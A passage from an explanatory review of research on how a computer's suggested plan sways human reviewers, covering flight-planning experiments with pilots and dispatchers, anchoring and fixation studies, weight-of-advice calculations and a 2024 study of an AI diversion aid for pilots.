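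There are also reasons besides the count to think the effect is probably real, though this experiment can't show whether it is large or small. The researchers predicted its direction, and chose the case to test it, before they saw any results. Case 1 also shows, much more convincingly, that pilots with a route finder stay closer to a forecast storm than pilots who draw their own route around it. That tendency did no harm in Case 1, but it would in Case 3.

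The 1994 paper ends by referring to a design's ability to "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". Even if the counts are exactly representative, this figure overstates the design's effect, because 10% of pilots chose the same route with no suggestion. The design can therefore account for the choices of about 30% of pilots.

The 40 percent figure also estimates how often people accept a computer's plan when the plan is bad, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust human review. The pilots' review had some value, since six of the ten in the automatic group rejected the bad route, and the same group agreed with the computer in 26 of 30 decisions when its suggestion was acceptable. But the estimate comes from ten people and one bad plan, and nearly all of them might have rejected a plan with a more obvious fault.

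### An unexplained change in the counts

Earlier figures complicate the comparison between the constraints and automatic versions. In December 1991, with 27 of the 30 pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots using the automatic version had chosen the poor route in Case 3, compared with one of seven using the sketching-only version and none of nine using the constraints version. In the 1994 paper, three pilots using the constraints version chose it. Only one pilot in that group had remained to be tested, so later testing can explain at most one of the three.

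Layton and colleagues do not explain the change. They may have rescored some of the routes. The progress report also describes the eastern route as a choice the pilots themselves thought poor, so the early figures may have left out pilots who took that route but defended it in the debriefing.

The two sets of figures support different conclusions. In the earlier set, none of the nine pilots who had to ask for a suggestion took the bad route, while four of the ten who got one unasked did. The one-sided probability for that split is about 0.05, which suggests that the unrequested display was the problem. In the final set, the counts are three and four, the probability is 0.5, and there is no evidence of a difference. The final figures deserve more weight because they come from the complete, published analysis, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely much on this comparison for either conclusion.

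### The repeat with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan routes for many flights a day, so they might be harder to mislead than pilots. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. The researchers wanted to know when the computer's suggestions improve or worsen a dispatcher's planning, and how the dispatcher's thinking changes.

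Smith et al. covered both dispatchers and pilots in their 1997 paper on brittleness. In the abstract, they report the influence of an early suggestion as a result of the whole study and give no separate numbers for dispatchers. This is enough to say in general terms that the finding extends to dispatchers, but not that they are as easily influenced as pilots.

Depending on the missing numbers, the repeat with dispatchers could turn a suggestive result into a fairly solid one or leave it as weak as before. Suppose there were nine dispatchers in each group. If, as with the pilots, about four in ten of the automatic group and about one in ten of the sketching-only group took the poor route, the combined count would be roughly 8 of 19 against 2 of 19, and the one-sided probability would fall to about 0.03. If only one dispatcher in each group took it, the combined count would be 5 of 19 against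 2 of 19, with a probability of about 0.20.

### Seeing the plan first, or seeing it at all?

Even with hundreds of participants, this design could not isolate the effect of showing the computer's plan first, because no group had to commit to a route before seeing the computer's. The constraints version comes closest because its users could sketch a route before asking for help, but they could also ask almost immediately.

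The result for the constraints group, in which three of the ten pilots took the poor route, is also hard to interpret. The computer suggested that route only if the pilot asked for no turbulence and no precipitation, and Layton and colleagues do not report how many of the ten did so. If all ten saw it, 30 percent accepted it, slightly below the automatic group's 40 percent. If only five saw it, 60 percent accepted it, and the requested suggestion was more persuasive than the unrequested one. The final counts do not support the idea that making people ask for a plan protects them from a bad one.

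Unlike pilots in the other groups, those in the sketching-only group saw no suggestion and had to build a route one leg at a time, looking closely at the map. In Case 1, the researchers thought this work made the pilots consider that the storm might move. If so, the danger in the other two versions may come less from seeing a plan than from not having to make one. An automatic version that required a sketch before the pilot could accept a suggestion would help distinguish these explanations.

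The order of the cases adds further uncertainty. Every pilot saw the poor suggestion in Case 3, after the computer had suggested good routes in Cases 1 and 2. This is realistic, because a decent tool will usually give good advice for a long time before it fails. But some of the trust that pilots in the automatic group showed in Case 3 could have come from the first two cases. They might have been more suspicious if they had seen the bad route first, and less suspicious after a year of good suggestions.

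The setting was also simpler than an airline's. Each pilot worked alone, without a first officer or dispatcher who might have objected to flying through the gap between the storms, and no aircraft was at risk. A second opinion might have prevented some of the bad choices, but the workload of a real cockpit might have caused more. Three decades later, in *Beyond Recommendations*, Feger, Dullenkopf and colleagues (2024) studied AI support for pilots' decisions about diversions, when a flight cannot reach its planned destination.

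## What did the pilots' own words show about how the suggestion misled them?

The four pilots who took the computer's poor eastern route in Case 3 accepted advice they should have rejected, so it is accurate to call them overreliant. But Layton and colleagues objected to the word because it doesn't tell a designer what to change. Pilots in this group looked at the weather, generated other routes and had reasons for turning them down, so a warning against trusting the computer too much might not be enough to fix the problem. To find out where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers studied recordings of the pilots thinking aloud.

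Smith and McCoy say that before collecting any data, they drew up categories for coding the recordings based on what they expected pilots to do, such as fixating on one solution. The published accounts follow a handful of pilots in detail. Each pilot is identified by a letter for the version of the tool (S for sketching-only, C for constraints, A for automatic) and a number.

### Drawing a route one leg at a time

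In Case 1, every pilot flying from Portland to Northbrook went north of the storm. Their routes diverged at Dupree, a navigational fix in South Dakota. From there, the pilots could continue to Redwood Falls in Minnesota, well clear of the storm, or turn towards Sioux Falls, which was more direct but close to the storm's forecast position. The computer's route turned towards Sioux Falls.

A pilot who was sketching a route zoomed in to choose the next leg after Dupree, and the enlarged map showed how close the Sioux Falls leg came to the storm. Layton and colleagues argue that seeing this while deciding where to go next made pilots ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them wondered aloud what to do "if the system moved further north". While drawing a detour south of the storm, which he didn't end up choosing, Pilot S1 remarked that the storm might move further south than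 forecast, and he adjusted the route to allow for it.

Pilots with the route finder saw the leg to Sioux Falls as part of a finished line across a map of the whole country. Pilot C4 asked the computer for a route, said he wanted to "check and make sure", and looked at the estimated time and fuel. The route was shorter than the original and would get him there with plenty of fuel, so he selected it. He checked only those estimates, which would have been just as good if the storm had been about to spread across the route.

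Pilot C3 had decided to go north before he asked for a route. Smith and colleagues quote him as saying he didn't want to get "anywhere near" the line of storms. Yet when the computer showed a route that passed close to the forecast storm, he said it looked like "about what I would have in mind". He had not said how far from the storms he wanted to stay, and he took that distance from the computer's route.

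This account is plausible, but one detail needs correcting. Layton and colleagues write that the pilots who took the computer's route often didn't display the airways. Their table shows that 14 of the 20 pilots with a route finder displayed them at some point in Case 1, including nine of the ten in the constraints group. Displaying the airways was evidently not enough to make pilots question the forecast. Perhaps they never zoomed in on Dupree, or perhaps the close-up leads pilots to question the forecast only when they have a leg to choose.

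Smith and colleagues concluded that the automatic suggestion affected two stages of planning, generating options and evaluating them. In their later paper on brittleness, they wrote that an early recommendation can also influence situation assessment. The recordings from Case 1 fit this broader description better, because asking where a storm might go is part of assessing the situation.

### How pilot A9 came back to the suggestion

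In Case 3, the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, pilot A9 started with the computer's eastern route on his screen. He compared it with the original route on time, fuel and turbulence before he looked at any weather information. This was a weak test because the original route ran straight into a storm that the aircraft could not climb over, and even a bad detour could easily be better than that.

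A9 then compared the weather on the two routes and sketched a western route, which turned at Amarillo towards Roswell. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet on the last third of this route. He rejected it because of the turbulence and took the computer's eastern route, but in the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one.

Several pilots in the automatic group reasoned similarly. Some drew the western route themselves, and others relaxed the limits and got it from the computer. Layton and colleagues think the pilots were wrong to reject a plan on a single criterion and to accept the computer's plan by default.

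The western route had turbulence, but A9 needed to weigh that against the drawback of the eastern route, which passed between two severe storms that might grow together. Pilot C8 evaluated the options more fully. He asked the computer for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, and got the same eastern route as A9. He also sketched a western route and, like A9, found moderate turbulence near the end. Instead of rejecting the route, he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, then tried to find out what was causing it. After sketching a second western route and spending considerable time on the weather trends, he chose the first western route and noted that he might have to change it later. A9 might have been able to climb above the turbulence too, since his aircraft could fly at 33,000 feet.

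Accepting the eastern route by default was a separate mistake. A9 could have rejected the western route for its turbulence, examined the eastern one just as critically, rejected it too and kept searching. Layton and colleagues found no sign that he or the others who reasoned this way considered how the weather around the eastern route might change.

But applying the same test to both routes would not have been enough. The computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so a pilot who checked the eastern route for turbulence would have found nothing wrong. He needed a test the computer hadn't already applied, such as asking what would happen if the storms grew.

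Having a finished plan available also makes it easier to accept one by default. Pilot S1 began Case 3 with only the original route, which he could not safely fly. He thought about going over the storms, but they were too high. He drew a western route and found that it left little fuel, looked briefly at going far to the east, and then drew a route far to the west, around the back of the storms. After trying one more western route, he settled on the far western one. It used more fuel than necessary, and S1 would clearly have benefited from some help. But whenever he was dissatisfied with a route, he had to keep planning, whereas A9 could stop because the computer's route was still on his screen.

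A pilot could choose well without reviewing the suggestion carefully. In Case 3, pilot C3 asked for a route with light turbulence and light precipitation, the same limits he had used in the first two cases. With those limits, the computer proposed the western route. C3 had looked only briefly at the weather. He saw that the new route added little time and avoided the storms on the original one, and accepted it. He never drew an alternative, and he seems to have examined his suggestion no more closely than A9 did. He chose well largely because his usual settings happened to produce the better route.

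### The pilot who needed no suggestion

One pilot chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. S6, who used the sketching-only version, spent a fair amount of time on the weather and then zoomed in on the area around Denver. The map showed moderate storms just south of Pueblo, on the way west. From Pueblo, he could go to Tucumcari or Amarillo, and he picked Amarillo because it was further from the storms. From there, he picked Wichita Falls over Abilene and Tucumcari, which took him between the two severe storms. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with the western one.

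S6 also planned the start of the flight from the forecast map. The current map showed no storms south of Pueblo. Like A9, he said in the debriefing that the western route was better.

Layton and colleagues describe S6's strategy as elimination by aspects, a term from psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 paper of that name. Someone who chooses this way takes one criterion at a time and discards every option that fails it, until one is left. This saves effort, but the result can depend on which criterion comes first. In Case 3, a pilot who began with turbulence would discard the western route, while a pilot who began with the risk of severe storms growing together would discard the eastern one. The term arguably fits A9 better than S6, because A9 discarded a whole route over one fault, while S6's main problem was comparing legs and never routes.

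Because of S6's case, designers also can't conclude from Case 1 that making pilots draw their own routes will reliably make them notice what is wrong with a route. In Case 1, working leg by leg on an enlarged map made pilots more cautious at Dupree, where the danger was right beside the leg they were choosing. In Case 3, the worst danger was several legs ahead, and the same way of working helped to hide it from S6.

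It also didn't make S6 look for alternatives. In Case 2, he drew a single route south of the storm, checked it for turbulence and chose it without opening the wind map. He seems to have treated his own first plan much as some other pilots treated the computer's.

### The designers made the same mistake

The researchers themselves failed to foresee the wider detours in Case 1. They wrote that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group by not thinking enough about the uncertain weather.

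The researchers overlooked the uncertainty even though they knew about the possible effect, had chosen the storm themselves and weren't under a pilot's time pressure. This suggests that general awareness of the problem doesn't offer much protection. But their admission is weak evidence that the computer's route caused the oversight, because they might also have missed the uncertainty if they had planned the case without a route finder.

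### What thinking aloud can and can't prove

Because pilots were randomly assigned to the three versions, there is good evidence that the version changed which routes they chose in Case 1. To explain how, the researchers relied mainly on what pilots said. In *Protocol Analysis*, the standard work on this method, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argue that people can usefully report what they are thinking about while they work. People's later explanations of why they did something are less dependable.

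On this view, the most trustworthy parts of the record are those where a pilot's remarks match the computer's log of his actions. If a pilot says that a storm might move and then draws his route further away from it, he was almost certainly thinking about the forecast's uncertainty, and this concern probably affected the route.

It is much harder to show that a pilot did not think of something. Layton and colleagues write only that there is "no evidence" C4 considered the uncertainty. In their conclusions, they make the stronger claim that pilots who saw the computer's suggestion in Cases 1 and 3 "clearly reasoned less (or not at all)" about the uncertainty. But people don't say everything they think. Sketching a route also takes longer than accepting one, so the sketching-only pilots probably had more time to mention the forecast. A count of how many pilots in each group mentioned it would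 have helped, especially one adjusted for how long each pilot talked, but neither the 1994 paper nor the longer NASA report gives one.

Some individual records don't fit a simple rule either. In Case 4, C8 asked for a route and got the northern one, but he reasoned at length about whether the forecast could be wrong and went south to be sure of avoiding the storm. S1, who had no suggestion, noticed that the storm was moving north and still chose the northern route to save fuel. A suggestion may make pilots less likely to think about uncertainty, but it clearly doesn't prevent them from doing so.

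The pilots probably had the necessary knowledge. Smith and McCoy quote one who said that a pilot looking at a forecast will wonder "how reliable is it?" In an earlier simulator study by the same research group, a crew refused to fly between two storms because "There's not 20 miles between them." That crew was more than two hours into a flight and looking at storms close ahead, which probably made the danger more obvious than it was on A9's map.

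A9's change of mind in the debriefing is harder to interpret, because the researchers' request to judge every route may have prompted the comparison he had skipped. S6, who never saw a suggestion, changed his mind in the same way, so a change of mind can't show that the computer caused the original mistake.

In different parts of their conclusions, the researchers blame the automatic group's poor choices on the pilots' failure to think about uncertainty and on their habit of rejecting a route on a single criterion. Both explanations could be true of A9, and the recordings don't show which mattered more. He might have rejected the eastern route, despite the turbulence on the western one, if he had thought about the storms growing, but he might also have gone west without considering the forecast if he had weighed the turbulence properly.

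The leg-by-leg explanation of Case 1 has a similar gap. The sketching-only pilots looked at different things from the others and also had to choose each leg themselves, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these two differences. So it can't show whether C4 would have become more cautious if the computer had given him the finished route and then made him zoom in on Dupree.

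## Which psychological processes can make a first plan hard to get away from?

A computer's plan could influence a reviewer in at least four ways, by affecting what they look at, which other options they generate, how they weigh the evidence and when they stop searching. The recordings of pilots thinking aloud contain hints of all four effects but aren't enough to separate them. Psychologists have had more success separating them in simpler tasks, such as guessing a number, solving a chess problem or choosing a restaurant. These tasks differ greatly from flight planning, but each suggests a process that could have misled the pilots and a way to check whether it did.

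### Starting from a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known anchoring experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

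One explanation is that people adjust from a starting value but don't adjust far enough. In a later version of the theory, people stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Suppose a pilot would accept passing a storm at any distance from 30 to 60 miles. If the computer's route passes at 20 miles, the pilot moves it out to 30. If it passes at 80 miles, the pilot moves it in to 60. The pilot and the storm are the same in both cases, but the final routes differ by 30 miles because the pilot stops at the first acceptable distance.

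People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. A pilot who sketches a route without help could anchor on the first few legs in the same way.

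Insufficient adjustment doesn't easily explain why people also anchor on reasonable values. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment in which prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All the prices were plausible, so people had no reason to adjust away from them. This matters for plan review because a computer's route usually looks acceptable too.

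Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different process, selective accessibility. To compare something with a given value, people imagine that the value is correct, and this brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are still easy to recall when people make their own estimate.

To test this, they asked 32 students to compare a landmark with a high or low number. Some, for example, said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, while others compared it with 25 metres. Half of the students then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. If the number alone caused the effect, it should have influenced both kinds of estimate equally. But estimates after the high and low numbers differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension was the same and by only 0.24 when it was different. With eight students in each condition,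 these effect sizes are imprecise, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

A pilot who asks whether the computer's route would work may mostly remember evidence that it would, such as gaps that stayed open. If so, thinking of reasons against the route should reduce its influence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts anchored less after listing arguments against the value they had seen. But insufficient adjustment could also explain this result, because such arguments could make people adjust further from the value.

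Both processes may occur. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites earlier work suggesting that people rely more on adjustment when they produced the starting value themselves, and more on selective accessibility when someone else supplied it. If so, selective accessibility is more likely to explain the effect of a computer's suggestion.

### Is a route an anchor?

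Anchoring research is mostly about numbers. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people usually adjust from an anchor "in numerical prediction", and *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on later research, defines anchoring as a shift in "a numeric judgement". Planning a route can also involve choices that aren't numerical. A pilot deciding whether to pass a storm at 20 miles or 40 can choose a distance in between, but can't compromise between passing north and passing south, because a route between the two would go through the storm.

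Still, a route contains numbers that a pilot can anchor on. In Case 1, pilot C3 seems to have let the computer's route set his distance from the storms. Probabilities can be anchors too. Tversky and Kahneman report that people passed up an even chance to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, with each marble replaced after it was drawn. The seven draws succeed only 48 percent of the time. They explained that people start from the 90 percent and don't come down far enough, which also makes them too optimistic about plans with many steps. A pilot could make this mistake with a route that depends on several storms all behaving as forecast.

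Anchoring in this narrower sense could therefore explain why a pilot passes a storm at 25 miles instead of 40, but it doesn't explain well why a pilot never considers passing on the other side. Calling both effects "anchoring" is harmless as long as the word only means that the first plan had too much influence, not that both effects had the same cause.

### A first solution can hold a person's attention

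The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, is closer to a pilot's choice between routes. It occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a person from finding a better one. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After solving several puzzles with one method, many people declared a similar-looking puzzle impossible because that method failed. People who had not seen the earlier puzzles solved it quickly.

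Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, studied the Einstellung effect in expert chess players. Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one. The players quickly found the five-move checkmate and then said they were looking for a shorter one. Half of the international masters found it, compared with 18 percent of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, every player who had missed the three-move checkmate found it.

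Candidate masters believed they were searching for alternatives, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. They spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter solution.

The researchers concluded that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. This estimate is rough, partly because of how they matched the groups. They matched the candidate masters with average players because nobody in either group found the short solution, but that doesn't show that the groups performed equally well.

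The effect could also persist after the first solution stopped working. Once the researchers had disabled the familiar checkmate, players who had already seen the position with it needed 78 seconds to find the short solution, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had never seen the original position. If a computer's route works the same way, a pilot who removes it from the map may still be slower to find a different one.

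However, the chess players remembered the first solution themselves, while a pilot gets the route from a computer and may never have seen one like it. A plan on a screen could plausibly hold attention as a remembered one does, but the chess experiments didn't test this.

A chess study suggests that an acceptable plan may be more of an obstacle to finding a better one than an obviously bad plan would be. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 novices a position in which a familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. The poor eastern route in Case 3 is harder to classify, because its danger depended on how the storms would develop, while a chess expert can work out from the board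 why a move is a blunder.

### Copying the plan after rejecting it

Design fixation is a similar effect in people creating something new. *Where next for fixation* (2017) describes the founding experiments, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Student designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Those who also saw a picture of an existing solution tended to copy its features, including its faults, and telling them to avoid the faulty features did not reduce the effect. Jansson and Smith defined fixation as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces.

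In plan review, a pilot who fixates on the computer's suggestion would draw similar routes even after rejecting it. For example, the pilot might reject a route between two storms and then sketch another through the same gap. Results from the Flight Planning Testbed are mixed. Pilots given an automatic suggestion explored less than pilots who could only sketch in Case 1, but more in Case 3.

The research on designers doesn't show how large the effect should be. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar approach, found that their methods and results varied widely.

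### Reading new evidence in favour of the leader

Even a pilot who looks at all the evidence and generates several routes may not judge the routes evenly. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, studied people choosing between two restaurants. As people learned about the restaurants one feature at a time, they interpreted new information as favouring whichever one they were leaning towards, even if they had started with no preference. A later review, *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice*, reports the same bias in choices among more than two options.

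Plan review often involves judging a single option. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) studied this kind of judgment by asking 118 students to imagine deciding whether to put a $150 gift towards a handheld computer. All the students read the same six descriptions of the computer, of which one was favourable (its functions), one was unfavourable (its $199 price) and four were neutral. Half read the favourable description first and the unfavourable one fifth, and the others read these two in the opposite order.

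Students who started with the good news rated the neutral descriptions an average of 6.06 on a nine-point scale of appeal, compared with 4.86 for those who started with the price. In the first group, 48 percent decided to buy, compared with 22 percent in the second. Every student read all the information, so the difference must have come from how they judged or weighed it rather than from selective searching.

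After each description, the researchers asked the students which way they were leaning, which might have created the bias. But in a study of risky choices, *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, removing such questions did not significantly change people's final decisions.

An early lead can even make people choose something they like less. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, had people choose between two restaurants after establishing which one each person liked less. The inferior restaurant was chosen by 41 percent of people when the order of information favoured neither, and by 62 percent when its good points came first. The two restaurants must have been fairly close in appeal, since so many people chose the inferior one even without the manipulation. People who chose the inferior restaurant were just as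 confident as those who chose the better one. A pilot's confidence in a computer's route may therefore be a poor sign of how fairly the pilot judged it.

This kind of distortion can occur without a biased search. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumer choices in which people did not look for information supporting their preferred product before they chose. One of the studies tested for such a search after the choice and found it. A log could therefore show that a pilot opened every relevant weather map, even if the pilot read them in the computer's favour. The chess players did keep looking at their first solution while searching, but they had to find the alternative themselves, which may explain the difference.

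### When is it reasonable to move toward the computer's plan?

People who study advice often measure its influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a dispatcher first estimates that a storm will delay a flight by 40 minutes. The computer estimates 60, and the dispatcher settles on 50. The weight given to the computer's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be zero if the dispatcher had ignored the advice and one if the dispatcher had adopted it completely.

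A weight of 0.5 isn't a bias in itself, because a good adviser deserves some weight. Say that the dispatcher's estimates are typically off by 20 minutes and the computer's by 10, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate combination then gives the computer a weight of

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

This would put the final estimate at 56 minutes, so the dispatcher who chose 50 moved too little. If the dispatcher had the smaller errors instead, the computer's estimate should get a weight of only 0.2, and moving to 50 would be too much. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases. If the dispatcher and the computer rely on the same forecast, their errors are not independent and this calculation no longer holds.

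Researchers can test for bias by comparing the weight people give advice with the weight it deserves. This is easy for a number from the wheel of fortune, which deserves no weight. For real advice, researchers need to know how accurate both the adviser and the person receiving the advice are.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI system then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 judgments, the share on the correct side of 50 percent rose from 61.8 percent to 66.2 percent. The AI was right 76.3 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by following it. The paper cites an earlier study of radiologists that also found people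 gave AI advice too little weight, and that named this "automation neglect".

But participants did not underuse the advice everywhere. The researchers told half of them that the AI gave the right recommendation for 83 percent of the people over 21 and 70 percent of those under 21. An "Over 21" recommendation is therefore about 2.8 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under (0.83 / 0.30). Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, multiplies the odds by that figure. A person who starts at 45 percent should move to about 69 percent, but participants with beliefs between 40 and 50 percent moved up by only about 8 points. A person who starts at 2.5 percent should move to about 7 percent, but participants who had put the chance at 10 percent or less moved from an average of 2.5 percent to 32 percent. (These averages include everyone, but people responded similarly whether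 or not they knew the AI's accuracy.)

By this standard, people revised their beliefs too little when they were unsure and too much when they were almost certain and the AI disagreed. However, the calculation uses their stated beliefs as given. People who are right only 62 percent of the time have good reason to doubt themselves even when they feel almost certain, so the large revisions may have been sensible. The AI and the participants also judged the same photographs, and some faces may have led both to the same mistake. It is therefore easier to say that participants underused the AI overall than to say which individual revisions were mistakes.

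These participants stated their own belief before they saw the recommendation. The pilots in the automatic group did not, so they have no first estimate from which to calculate a weight of advice. Any study of plan-first presentation has this problem, because if researchers ask for a first estimate, the plan no longer comes first.

Another way to test for bias is to vary only the order of the information, as Bond and colleagues did. Their two groups ended up with the same information, so a difference in their decisions is hard to defend as reasonable updating, unless people took the order as a sign of what mattered most. Researchers can use this test without knowing how much weight each piece of information deserves.

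### Observations that would tell the processes apart

Several of these processes could affect the same pilot, and any of them could lead more pilots to choose a suggested route. Researchers therefore can't tell the processes apart by counting which routes pilots chose. The table lists more specific observations that could distinguish them.

| Process | What it mainly affects | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
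|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | When the pilot stops | Pilots change an unacceptable route only until it is barely acceptable | Pilots continue well past the first acceptable route |
| Selective accessibility | What the pilot remembers | After seeing the route, pilots recall more reasons why it would work | Pilots recall the same reasons whether or not they saw the route, but still favour it |
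| Einstellung effect | What the pilot looks at | Pilots say they are looking for alternatives while their eyes stay near the suggested route | Pilots look over the whole map as thoroughly as those who saw no suggestion |
| Design fixation | Which options the pilot generates | Pilots who reject the route draw new ones with the same faults | Their new routes are as varied as those of pilots who saw no suggestion |
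| Distortion of evidence | How the pilot weighs information | Pilots rate the same weather report as better news for whichever route is ahead | Their ratings don't depend on which route is ahead |
| Reasonable updating | How far the pilot moves toward the advice | Pilots move further toward a more accurate computer, and the order of information makes no difference | Pilots move just as far toward a route they know is random |

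## Have later studies of professionals found the same effect?

Later studies of pilots, air traffic controllers, radiologists and pathologists have mostly found that wrong advice from a computer makes their decisions worse. But only one of these studies involved a decision much like choosing a new route around a storm, and it had just eight pilots in each group.

### A diversion aid that ignored the traffic

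In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to land when a flight could not continue to its destination. The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flying hours. All but two were first officers. Each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone while thinking aloud, with a diversion aid on a tablet beside the controls.

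The researchers built four versions of the aid and gave each to eight pilots. All four had a table of nearby airports showing their runways and weather, the flying time to each, and the fuel that would be left on arrival.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | The plain table |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with coloured warnings |
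| Continuous hints | The table, with coloured warnings | The table, with the warnings adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | The table, with coloured warnings | Up to three recommended airports, with coloured warnings |

An entry turned yellow if the airport barely met a criterion, such as a minimum amount of fuel, and red if the airport failed it. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. It combined so many criteria that a pilot could not easily tell why one airport scored higher than another.

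Every pilot worked through the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, because four other pilots who had discussed the scenario beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI, so the recommendation made no visible difference. Many would generally have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

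The third scenario was designed so that the aid's top recommendation was a poor choice. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land there. The aid ranked Hanover first, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections for passengers. But the aid did not account for traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. In the real closure on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up.

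The researchers had good reason to think that pilots could spot the traffic problem, because the four pilots in the earlier discussion had raised it without prompting. The researchers also told all the participants that the aid considered only the information in its table, and encouraged them to consider other factors. If a pilot mentioned the traffic, the experimenters replied, as air traffic control would have, that Hanover was running out of room.

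| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as pilots with no AI to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. The 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided probability of 0.02. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference, because it relies on an approximation that works poorly for such small counts. The exact test is more reliable here, but the result is still fragile. If one more pilot without AI had chosen Hanover, the ratio would have been three and the probability about 0.07. This was also one of three comparisons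 between a version of the AI and no AI, and a simple correction for that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.06. The other two comparisons were not significant, with probabilities of 0.14 for hints and 0.28 for hints and recommendations together.

The difference in the Berlin column is much larger. Seven pilots without AI chose Berlin, and none with recommendations did. If the version made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that extreme, in that direction, about seven times in 10,000. The researchers did not plan this comparison, so the result calls for some caution, but only a large correction would make chance a plausible explanation. As in Case 1 of the 1994 experiment, the evidence that the tool changed pilots' choices is stronger than the evidence that it made those choices worse.

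It is also less clear that recommendations stopped pilots from thinking about the traffic. Five pilots without AI avoided Hanover because of the traffic, compared with two who had recommendations (one-sided probability of about 0.16). The other two pilots who avoided Hanover without AI had not noticed the traffic problem and preferred Berlin because it was closer.

These counts also weaken Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that continuous hints let pilots think further beyond the aid's limits than recommendations did. Only three pilots with hints alone avoided Hanover because of the traffic, compared with two in the recommendations group. Pilots with both hints and recommendations did as well as pilots with no AI, but groups of eight are too small to show whether the combination was the reason.

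Haste does not explain the choice of Hanover, since nobody was short of time in this scenario and the four groups took about equally long to decide. All eight pilots with recommendations also considered airports they had thought of themselves, often by asking what the airline preferred or by looking for places they knew. In Case 3 of the 1994 experiment, most of the pilots with an automatic suggestion had also put another kind of route on the screen. In both studies, pilots could have an alternative and still miss what was wrong with the suggestion.

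Whether the pilots started from the recommendations may have mattered more. Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the recommendations and worked out their own answer, and two of them thought of the traffic. None of the five who considered the recommended airports did. But the three who ignored the recommendations chose to do so, and they may have been more independent thinkers to begin with.

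### Red warnings and the airline's preference

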